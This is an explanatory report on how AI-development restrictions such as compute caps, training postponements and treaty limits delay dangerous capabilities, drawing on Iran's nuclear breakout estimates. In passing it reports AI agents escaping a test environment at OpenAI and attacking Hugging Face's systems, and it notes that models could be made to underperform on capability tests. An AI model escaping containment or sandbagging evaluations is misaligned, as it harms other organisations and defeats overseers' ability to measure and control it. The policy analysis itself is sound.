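# How much time safety restrictions add before an AI developer reaches a dangerous capability

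## What is being measured, and compared with what

Restrictions on AI development are laws, commitments or technical measures that make it slower or harder for a company to build more capable AI systems. For example, a government might cap the number of chips a developer may hold, or a company might postpone a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. People who favour such measures mostly argue that they allow more time for safety research, better security or legislation. How much time a restriction adds is, in principle, an empirical question about how much later a dangerous capability arrives than it would have without the restriction.

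The question became pressing on 28 July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In the full text, reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), they worried that AI companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to control the results. No laboratory felt able to slow down alone, a situation that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared to the prisoner's dilemma.

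On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined him the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Two plans appeared in November, one to cap research computing power and one to set shared limits on capability. Amodei also announced that month a waiting period and a postponed training run at Anthropic. All of this was called "pacing", but Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that no one knew what the word meant or how to implement it. Comparing how much time the plans would add requires common units.

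### Computing power, software efficiency and effective compute

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which describes how AI coding agents have changed the company's work, divides AI research into its inputs (the agents, data, human labour and computing power), the research process, and the output, which is more capable models. Most proposed restrictions target computing power, or "compute".

Some of a developer's chips answer customers' requests, which does little to improve the next model. The rest of its compute is mostly R&D compute, which is used for experiments, AI agents working as researchers, and training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example company that uses 64% of its compute for R&D that advances capabilities and 19% for customers, with most of the remainder idle or going to safety work and misuse filters. When the same company is slowed down,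 capabilities R&D gets 19% and customers get 51%. These categories overlap. Larsen and Dean count any computation that improves capabilities as capabilities R&D, even if it also helps safety, and they include customers' conversations if the company later trains on them.

How soon a developer reaches a dangerous capability depends on software efficiency as well as chips. Software efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a unit of computation, and it keeps rising as researchers find ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, credits better algorithms with a "massive reduction" in the computation needed for a given level of capability.

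Effective compute is the computation used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer quadruples its training computation every year while its software becomes 2.5 times as efficient. Its effective compute then grows tenfold a year. If a regulator freezes the developer's training computation, effective compute still grows 2.5-fold a year from software improvements alone. Growth may well be slower than that, because the experiments that yield better algorithms need chips too. Barnett found that among innovations that took significant resources to develop, the resources required doubled each year.

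### Delay, slowdown factor and breakout time

The milestone is the stated capability whose arrival date is in question. If reaching it takes 100 times today's effective compute, a developer whose effective compute grows tenfold each year gets there in 2 years. If a restriction lowers that growth to threefold each year, the developer needs about 4.2 years, since four years of tripling gives a factor of 81.

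The delay is the difference between the two dates, 2.2 years. The slowdown factor is the ratio of the two durations, 4.2 divided by 2, or 2.1. Both describe the same restriction, and it is easy to slide from one to the other, but they behave differently. If the milestone requires *M* times today's effective compute and growth is *g* times a year, the time needed is log *M* / log *g*. Dividing the restricted time by the unrestricted time makes *M* drop out:

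slowdown factor = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1

The factor is therefore the same for near and distant milestones, but the delay grows with distance. It is 1.1 years for a milestone 10 times away and 3.3 years for one 1,000 times away. Knowing that a policy "halves the speed of progress" is not enough to tell how much time it adds without also knowing how far away the milestone is.

Constant growth is a simplification that will be important to drop later. AI systems already help build their successors, so progress may speed up as a milestone approaches, and a restriction may slow development more at one stage than at another. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compares a minimum on the compute that companies must devote to customers and safety with a rule that only models at least nine months old may assist AI research. The group projects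 that the rule on older models would allow faster progress than the compute minimum at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. A slowdown factor is therefore an average over some stretch of development, and it is hard to interpret without knowing where that stretch begins and ends.

Breakout time is instead the time an actor that breaks the rules would need to get from the permitted level to the dangerous one. *AI breakout time* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, borrows the idea from the nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep that country at least a year away from a bomb. In the example above, suppose the dangerous level is still 100 times today's effective compute and a treaty permits everyone to reach 10 times. A cheater whose effective compute grows tenfold a year needs one year to cover the rest. If the treaty also keeps chips scarce, so that the cheater's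 effective compute grows only threefold a year, the breakout time rises to 2.1 years. If the treaty permits 30 times instead of 10, a cheater whose effective compute grows tenfold a year needs only about six months.

As long as everybody obeys that treaty, the delay never ends. A breakout time of one year and a delay of one year therefore measure different things. Breakout time is how long inspectors have to notice a violation, and it depends on both the best model a cheater can start from and the number of chips it can gather. The LessWrong essay suggests, as a rough illustration, that a pause permitting a stronger model with *N* chips might have about the same breakout time as one permitting a weaker model with 2*N* chips.

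### Starting date, counterfactual and actor

An estimate of delay depends on when the restriction starts, even if no date is stated. Suppose the restriction in the example begins a year from now. By then the developer has covered a factor of 10 at full speed and has another factor of 10 to go, which takes 2.1 years at the slower rate. The milestone arrives after 3.1 years, so the delay is 1.1 years, half of what the same rule would have added if it had started immediately. Larsen and Dean include a date in their own estimate for this reason. They estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities R&D *from January 2027* would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast AI-driven progress, by roughly a year.

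The counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the restriction, is harder to establish because nobody observes it. It is hard to estimate partly because developers sometimes slow down voluntarily. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Holland & Knight report that OpenAI then paused its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, and slowed other development. A law requiring the same pause in the same weeks would have added no further delay.

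The unrestricted rate of progress is also in dispute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated Anthropic from the inside. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. IFP, a think tank in Washington, points out that independent benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no speed-up as of August 2026. The results probably differ partly because METR could include models that Anthropic had not released.

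When underlying progress speeds up, the effect on the delay depends on whether the restriction fixes the developer's speed or reduces it proportionally. If the rate of progress in the example doubled, the unrestricted developer would cover the factor of 100 in one year instead of two. A restriction that holds growth at 3 times a year would still put the milestone at 4.2 years, so the delay would rise from 2.2 to 3.2 years. A restriction that divides the developer's speed by 2.1 would put the milestone at 2.1 years, so the delay would fall to 1.1 years. A forecaster therefore has to decide which kind of restriction a given policy imposes, and most real policies probably fall somewhere in between.

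The delay also depends on whose milestone is being measured. So far the example has had a single developer. If a rival trails it by seven months, is not subject to the restriction and keeps its old pace, the rival reaches the milestone after about 2.6 years. The restricted developer's delay is still 2.2 years, but the world's is only seven months.

That is too pessimistic if the rival depends on the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the American developers closely. They follow partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If they lost that help entirely, the world's delay in the example would be about 14 months, using the larger gap. The same policy produces a different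 delay depending on whether it is measured for the restricted developer, the rival or the rule-breaker.

### Ways to fix the milestone

"Dangerous AI" is not a milestone, because two people could watch it arrive and disagree about the date. Forecasters of AI research tend to use milestones defined by what AI can replace. Three of them, all used by the AI Futures Project, recur in the literature on delays:

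- **Automated Coder**: AI for which a leading company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR)**: AI that fully automates AI research at the level of the best humans.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)**: AI that outdoes top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

The choice among these can decide the result. In one illustration, the AI Futures Project puts the time from Automated Coder to TED-AI at 1.5 years at full speed. Suppose a restriction with a slowdown factor of 2.1 takes effect on the day Automated Coder arrives. The delay is zero if measured to Automated Coder, but about a year and eight months if measured to TED-AI.

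A second approach uses a score. The AI Futures Project suggests that regulators track something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. An index gives a clear date and a trend line to extrapolate. It also gives companies a reason to make their models underperform on the test, although the group thinks auditors could probably catch this. Other proposals use a hazardous task instead. The LessWrong essay on breakout time counts as dangerous any AI that can improve itself fully autonomously or enable a biological weapons attack. Such a task is closest to what people fear, but it is hard to test safely and doesn't show how far a model is from being able to do it.

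In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argues for comparing models instead by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen (Pachocki, 2026). Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, and lower is better. If the logarithms are natural, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and 0.70 means about 50%.

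OpenAI published its own figures, measured on a fixed sample of company code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and around 0.76 for the point at which models began to consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between roughly 0.70 and 0.68. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until methods for monitoring AI have reached some concrete goal (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted that he named neither a first limit nor a date.

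Perplexity has a clear advantage over counting chips because it reflects gains in software efficiency. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) preferred it to compute for that reason. Its weaknesses are considerable, and Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists several that Pachocki himself concedes. Laboratories test on different data, and the measure misses what models gain from reasoning step by step after their initial training. Nobody knows the lowest possible value, and near it a small improvement may hide a large gain in ability, so it is risky to use a straight line to forecast when models will reach 0.70. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them look closer to any shared limit, though an adjustment could fix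 that.

The delay from such a limit depends as much on the pace of monitoring research as on the pace of AI development. If developers would reach the limit in 12 months, they wait six months if the monitoring goal takes 18 months, and not at all if it takes nine. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, objected that algorithms would keep improving while developers waited. This is an overhang, unused capacity that builds up under a restriction and allows fast progress once it ends, so a six-month wait could delay a later milestone by much less than six months.

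### What each restriction acts on

Larsen and Dean observe that any of these plans that slows development must either reduce an input or make developers use their inputs less efficiently. Their example of the latter is forgoing "neuralese", reasoning in a form that humans cannot read, even where it would work better. Sorting the main types of restriction this way shows what each one leaves unrestricted.

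| Restriction | What it acts on | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap on chips held | All of a developer's computation | Software efficiency, though probably more slowly |
| Compute cap on a single training run | The size of the largest run | Experiments, smaller runs, software efficiency |
| Compute cap on the share used for R&D | Experiments, automated researchers and training | The total stock of chips |
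| Waiting period before a new model may assist research | The quality of AI research labour | Chips, human research, work by older models |
| Postponed training run | The date of the next large model | Smaller experiments, data, algorithms |
| Access restriction | Outsiders' use of a model, including for distillation | The developer's own research |
| Built-in safeguard | The efficiency with which a developer uses its inputs | The quantity of every input |

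The three kinds of compute cap are easy to confuse. A developer limited to using 15% of its chips for R&D can double its R&D compute by doubling its stock of chips, which a cap at a fixed number of chips would prevent. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) call the waiting period a deployment lag, and it does not limit chip use. They expect a cap to slow development immediately and a lag to slow it more in the long run, and would ideally combine the two.

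Delaying a finished model's public release for extra testing does not count as pacing, according to ChinaTalk, because the developer's capabilities keep growing internally. The delay may still slow rivals, who have to wait longer for something to copy.

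## Counting inputs: from nuclear breakout time to limits on chips

The most direct way to estimate how long a dangerous capability will stay out of reach is to count the physical inputs it requires and divide by the rate at which someone could supply them. Negotiators did this for the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran (the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action), and advocates of an AI breakout time have borrowed the method. The Iranian estimate has a record of more than ten years, including the collapse of the agreement it was meant to support, whereas no AI agreement has a comparable record.

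### How negotiators arrived at one year

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that fuels a nuclear explosion. Weapons-grade uranium contains about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas at high speed, and engineers count the effort in separative work units (SWU). In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director-general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), put the effort for one bomb at about 5,000 SWU. By "one bomb" he meant about 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium, following the agency's definition of a "significant quantity". Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, delivered 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. The breakout time follows from a division:

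breakout time in years ≈ 5,000 / (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

Shortly before the deal, Iran was running about 9,000 IR-1s, which gives a breakout time of 6.7 months at 1 SWU each. That assumes starting from natural uranium. Iran also held several tonnes of uranium enriched to 3.5%, and most of the effort of enrichment goes into those first few per cent. Heinonen estimated that Iran needed only three months if it started from this enriched uranium.

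The US negotiators worked backwards from a target breakout time. According to a former US nuclear official in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), they were told to obtain a breakout time of one year and keep it there for a decade or more. The official compared the inputs to sliders. A negotiator could, for example, concede a larger stock of uranium in return for fewer centrifuges.

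A one-year breakout target allows about 5,000 SWU of enrichment work a year, or roughly 5,000 IR-1 centrifuges. The agreement let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 of the approximately 19,000 it had installed. At about 1 SWU a year each, they would take 11.9 months to do 5,000 SWU of work. The centrifuge limit alone would have achieved much less, since Heinonen's figures imply a breakout time of about five months for 5,060 IR-1s with plenty of 3.5% uranium.

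The deal therefore had to limit the other inputs too. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* lists a cut in the uranium stock from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg. Albright and Burkhard's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* puts the amount of 3.5% uranium needed for one bomb at 1,250 kg. Iran also agreed not to enrich above 3.67%. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) explains that enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the total effort, so a stock at that level would have greatly shortened the remaining work. Iran also put 1,000 second-generation centrifuges, the IR-2m, into storage. Heinonen rated these at 5 SWU a year each, so they could have roughly doubled the permitted capacity.

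The simple division leaves out the 300 kg that Iran kept, which shortens the time, and breakages and badly tuned machinery, which lengthen it. Albright and Burkhard's calculator, which they adjusted using detailed simulations of Iran's plants, gave 12.4 months for January 2016, when the deal took effect. The US government's figure was 12 months.

### What the year assumed

The same calculator gave seven to eight months if Iran reinstalled the stored IR-2m machines. The official estimate assumed that Iran would not reinstall them. Albright and Burkhard report that senior Energy Department officials privately told one of them about this assumption more than once, while the deal's advocates publicly emphasised twelve months. The White House fact sheet gave a breakout time of "at least one year" and omitted the assumption. In remarks reproduced by the U.S. Institute of Peace, an American official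 said the government was "very confident in the technical underpinnings".

Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, argued in the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges* that Iran's true breakout time was three months. He halved the twelve-month estimate to six because a crude weapon might need 13 kg of weapons-grade uranium instead of 27. He cut it to four because Iran could turn some of its near-20% uranium from solid form back into gas, and to three because Iran could reinstall stored centrifuges.

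In the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*, Graham Allison and Gary Samore disputed each step. They argued that a country building its first bomb would probably want more material than an expert needs, and that the deal would require Iran to dilute its surplus uranium or ship it abroad. Reassembling the stored centrifuges would take weeks or months, under constant surveillance. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* notes that during its fastest expansion Iran installed about 5,000 centrifuges in one year and 6,000 in the next, so it could hardly bring back 13,000 at once.

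Kuperman conceded that the administration's assumptions led to about a year. His argument about solid uranium became much weaker once the final text limited the stock to 300 kg "or the equivalent in other chemical forms". The objection about stored centrifuges remained more convincing, given the estimate of seven to eight months. Competent people could therefore look at the same limits and estimate anything from three months to a year.

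The figure also covered only the time needed to produce the material for a bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), US intelligence thought in 2015 that the remaining steps would take a year, but that Iran could carry them out while still enriching. On that view, a finished weapon was also about a year away. The White House described this as a separate timeline of "at least a year". Other assessments put the two stages further apart. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020, which the Arms Control Association cites, estimated six months for the material and two years for the bomb.

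A bigger omission was that the one-year estimate covered only declared facilities, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* calls this a "sneak-out". Defense One's official expected a breakout that relied on secret sites alone to take much longer. Albright and Burkhard, however, estimated 3.1 months for a hypothetical secret plant with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, supplied with uranium that Iran had already enriched elsewhere. The two views are compatible because the official's includes the time needed to build the plant, while Albright and Burkhard assume it is already built.

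Heinonen divided breakout time into detection time and action time, and only the action time is available for a response. Inspectors would notice an open violation within about two weeks. If Iran concealed its work, they would have to rely on environmental samples, which take at least two months to analyse, and then on a second set, which would take at least another month. Confirming a concealed violation could therefore use up a quarter of the one-year breakout time.

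The limits also had end dates. In *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework*, reprinted by Iran Watch, Barack Obama said that better centrifuges could shrink breakout times "almost down to zero" by years 13 to 15 of the deal. The State Department walked this back, according to The Times of Israel's *Washington walks back 'near-zero' Iran breakout time comment*. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016), which had seen Iran's confidential enrichment plan, estimated a breakout time of four months in year 13.

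### What happened after 2018

The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. By February 2020, Albright and Burkhard's estimate had fallen to 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. Much of that range came from uncertainty about whether some of the uranium was enriched to 3.5% or 4.5%. A State Department official put the breakout time at as little as one week in March 2022, and in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency said it was "probably less than one week".

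Iran's breakout time had fallen from a year to a week without a breakout, and in 2025 US intelligence still judged that Iran was not building a weapon. Breakout time measures how quickly a country could break out if it tried. It doesn't measure how likely the country is to try, though it is easy to misread as a countdown.

According to State Department officials cited by the Congressional Research Service, returning to the old limits would not have restored the full year either, because Iran had learned to operate more advanced centrifuges. Iran would keep that experience even if it put the machines in storage.

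The estimate also depended on inspectors, whom Iran shut out after the US and Israeli air strikes of June 2025. In November 2026, The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported that the IAEA still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. American estimates now tend to cover the whole path to a weapon. The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say* puts that time at three to six months as of just before the 2025 strikes, and nine months to a year after them. Those figures include the time to build the bomb, so they aren't comparable with the one week above.

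### A breakout time for AI

A September 2026 LessWrong essay on AI breakout time proposes a pause in which governments would set the permitted level of capability so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from that level to a dangerous one. The adjustable inputs would include the starting model, chips and quality of algorithms available to a developer breaking the pause.

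Two to three years is much longer than the Iranian target because AI progress is harder to predict than enrichment, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The author wants to be confident that the true breakout time is at least one year, because governments and international bodies react slowly and many hold their top-level meetings only once a year. The author would therefore accept an estimate of three years that turns out to be one, but not an estimate of one year that turns out to be four months.

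The author believes that at current rates AI could fully automate its own improvement within one to two years. Freezing development at today's level would therefore fall short of the target of two or three years, unless chips also became much scarcer. The author suggests destroying the weights of the strongest models, including GPT-6. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. If a better algorithm leaked later, the authorities could order the destruction of the best remaining model and fall back on the previous one. The author chose which models to destroy by gut instinct, and gives no calculation like the division by 5,000 SWU to show that destroying them would yield two or three years.

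### Limits in operations and chips

The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence until it is safe, gives more explicit numbers. In November 2025 its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, drafted a treaty to be led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. For further training of existing models, the ban would start at 10^23.

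These limits are low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, would have been illegal. The team would rather set the limits too low than too high because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities.

A limit on operations is hard to enforce unless inspectors know where the chips are, so the draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, work together or have links faster than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than ordinary internet connections. The cluster limit serves the same purpose as the limit of 5,060 centrifuges. Scher and colleagues explain that it should make an illegal run on unmonitored chips "infeasibly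 slow".

The calculation is also the same. The draft rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second, or about 10^15. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that each delivers 40% of that. Sixteen chips then perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, and

10^24 / (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 156 million seconds ≈ 5 years

A thousand chips would need 29 days. The table also includes a run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit, as a stand-in for a dangerous level.

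| H100s | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Five years is a comfortable margin for training a new model from scratch. The margin for improving an existing model is shorter, because 16 chips could reach the separate limit of 10^23 operations in about six months. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need further study.

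### Why a fixed limit erodes

All these times assume that the computation needed for a given capability stays the same, but it falls as software becomes more efficient. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) conclude in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the largest developers reach a new capability first, and that more actors can afford to follow as the required computation shrinks. A fixed limit on computation that only a few companies could dangerously exceed at first will eventually allow everyone enough computation to develop the dangerous capability.

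Suppose a capability needs 100 times the permitted computation. If efficiency improves *k*-fold a year, the permitted computation will be enough after log 100 / log *k* years. That is 3.7 years for a 3.5-fold annual improvement and 2 years for a tenfold one.

The delay is smaller than that, since reaching the capability would have taken time even without the limit. Suppose developers are at the permitted level today and would otherwise have quadrupled their training computation every year. With efficiency improving 3.5-fold a year, their effective compute would have grown 14-fold a year and increased by the required factor of 100 in about 1.7 years, so the limit adds roughly two years. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the limit would add only nine months.

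*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement each year, which would close the gap in 4.4 years. Progress may be faster now. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing twice as fast as before. If efficiency gains had also doubled in speed, they would be about eightfold a year and would close the gap in 2.2 years. But capabilities also depend on the number of chips, so efficiency gains may not have doubled in speed.

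Some of the much larger figures in circulation measure prices. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. This is the cost of *using* a model, which falls when chips get cheaper or when distillation yields a smaller model that does as well. Neither necessarily reduces the operations needed to train a dangerous model from scratch, so using 13 as the value of *e*, which would close the gap in 1.8 years, is probably too pessimistic. Models that need less computation to run still matter for breakout, because they let a cheater run more AI researchers on a fixed number of chips.

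Erosion also changes what a sensible cheater would do. According to the table, 1,000 chips would take 7.9 years to perform 10^26 operations. If efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year and the cheater can use the improvements, it would finish sooner, after 2.6 years, by waiting 1.8 years and then training for under ten months.

Governments could keep lowering the limit instead. If algorithms became 3.5 times more efficient each year, governments would have to cut the permitted training run by a factor of 12 over two years, to about 8 × 10^22 operations, to hold capability constant. But 16 unmonitored chips could then exceed the limit in five months rather than the original five years. To restore the five years, governments would have to let people keep only one unmonitored chip. Scher and colleagues try to avoid this by also restricting research into better algorithms. Their draft also lets the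 treaty organisation's director change the limits immediately in an emergency. The change lasts 30 days unless the leading governments approve it.

### Chips outside the count

Undeclared chips are the counterpart of Iran's secret sites. No treaty yet requires owners to declare their chips, so the closest available figure is the number of chips whose owners researchers cannot identify. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Most of those million chips probably belong to ordinary small companies. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal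 where it is, and the facilities that Epoch had located held only 15% of the total.

Hidden chips are harder to find at smaller sites. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its building. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units resemble those of a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder still, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

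According to the table, a site with 10,000 chips would need 9.5 months to perform 10^26 operations, and a site with 100,000 would need less than a month. If clusters of that size can stay hidden, the AI breakout time under this treaty could be well under a year, whatever happens at the monitored sites.

A cheater could also spread its chips out. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) worry about training runs that combine many distant clusters of 5,000 chips. Each cluster would draw about 6 megawatts, as many existing data centres do. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips themselves from the factory onwards.

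Such tracking should be easier for AI than for centrifuges. According to the LessWrong essay, most centrifuge components have at least one supplier each in the West, China and Russia. But one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could therefore track new production reliably, and that governments could halt it in the worst case. Chips already in circulation would be harder to track.

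### Where the analogy breaks down

AI helps researchers build better AI, so a cheater may speed up along the way, whereas enriched uranium does not make centrifuges spin faster. In the earlier example, a cheater needed one year to get from 10 times today's effective compute to 100 times. If stronger models double the pace of research over that stretch, the breakout time falls to six months. Setting the permitted level close to the dangerous one is therefore risky, because the last stretch is also the fastest. The size of this effect is an empirical question, and studies of AI research provide more direct evidence about it than chip counts can.

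The starting point is also harder to control with AI. Iran could dilute its uranium or ship it abroad, and inspectors could weigh what was left. A model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and once its developer has published the weights, no government can recall them. A cheater can always start from the best published model, and perhaps from a better one if it has stolen the weights or used distillation. Algorithms can also leak, and a leaked method that tripled software efficiency would cut the 9.5 months for 10,000 chips to just over three months.

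The largest difference is in how uncertain the dangerous quantity is. Kuperman and his critics disagreed by only about a factor of two over the uranium needed for a bomb, because the physics of nuclear weapons limited the range of plausible estimates. Estimates for AI have no comparable constraint. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed treaties that would ban training runs above a fixed size, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, that thousandfold range corresponds to 5.5 years of progress. The proposals also differ over what governments should permit, so the range doesn't only reflect uncertainty about where the danger lies. Even so, the LessWrong author's allowance for a threefold error looks small by comparison.

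## Extending past trends: what slower growth in computing power would do

Counting a developer's chips helps estimate how long it needs to perform a certain number of operations, but not how capable the resulting model will be. Past trends offer a way to estimate how models' abilities depend on developers' computing power, because both have grown fairly steadily for years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used these trends to estimate how much later AI would reach certain abilities if computing power grew more slowly. They were considering a slowdown in investment, but a legal cap also slows the growth of computing power, so their equations are a natural starting point for estimating a cap's effect.

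### Capability in hours of human work

They measure capability by time horizon, a metric developed by METR. An AI system's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for the tasks that the system completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is measured. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the shorter time at which it crosses 80%.

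A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. The AI usually works several times faster than a person, and it cannot do every such task. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times come to each task without background knowledge, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new hire two hours.

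From 2019 to 2025 the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year.

### From computing power to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues start from the observation that the time horizon and R&D compute, which they define as training plus experiments, have each grown at a constant rate. They reconstructed OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025 using tax filings and data from Epoch AI. To convert dollars into operations, they had to make some guesses about which chips the company used and what it paid for them. On a logarithmic chart, the time horizon and R&D compute follow roughly straight lines with nearly the same slope.

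Two lines that rise together don't show that one drives the other, and OpenAI's staff grew quickly over the same years too. The causal claim comes from two equations. One makes the time horizon depend on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, A is software efficiency, C is training computation and F is some unspecified smooth function. The other equation is a standard one from the economics of research and describes how software efficiency improves:

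dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the computation spent on experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra progress comes from extra experiments, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The derivation has four steps.

1. Dividing the equation for software efficiency by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experiments stayed at the same scale, growth would slow down as A rose.
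2. Growth in A therefore settles at the rate where E^λ and A^β rise equally fast, which means that growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.
3. From the equation for the time horizon, growth of Y = *s* × (growth of C + growth of A). Here *s* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.
4. If training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total. Substituting gives:

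growth of Y = *s* × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Since the time horizon and R&D compute both grew at constant rates, *s* must have been constant too. If *s* stays constant, the time horizon's growth rate will remain proportional to that of R&D compute, so halving the growth rate of R&D compute would halve that of the time horizon.

These growth rates are logarithmic, so half of a fourfold annual increase is a twofold one. For example, suppose that R&D compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year and the time horizon has been doubling every 7 months. If growth in R&D compute slows to 1.8-fold a year, the time horizon doubles every 14 months, which is a slowdown factor of 2.

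### A check on two model families

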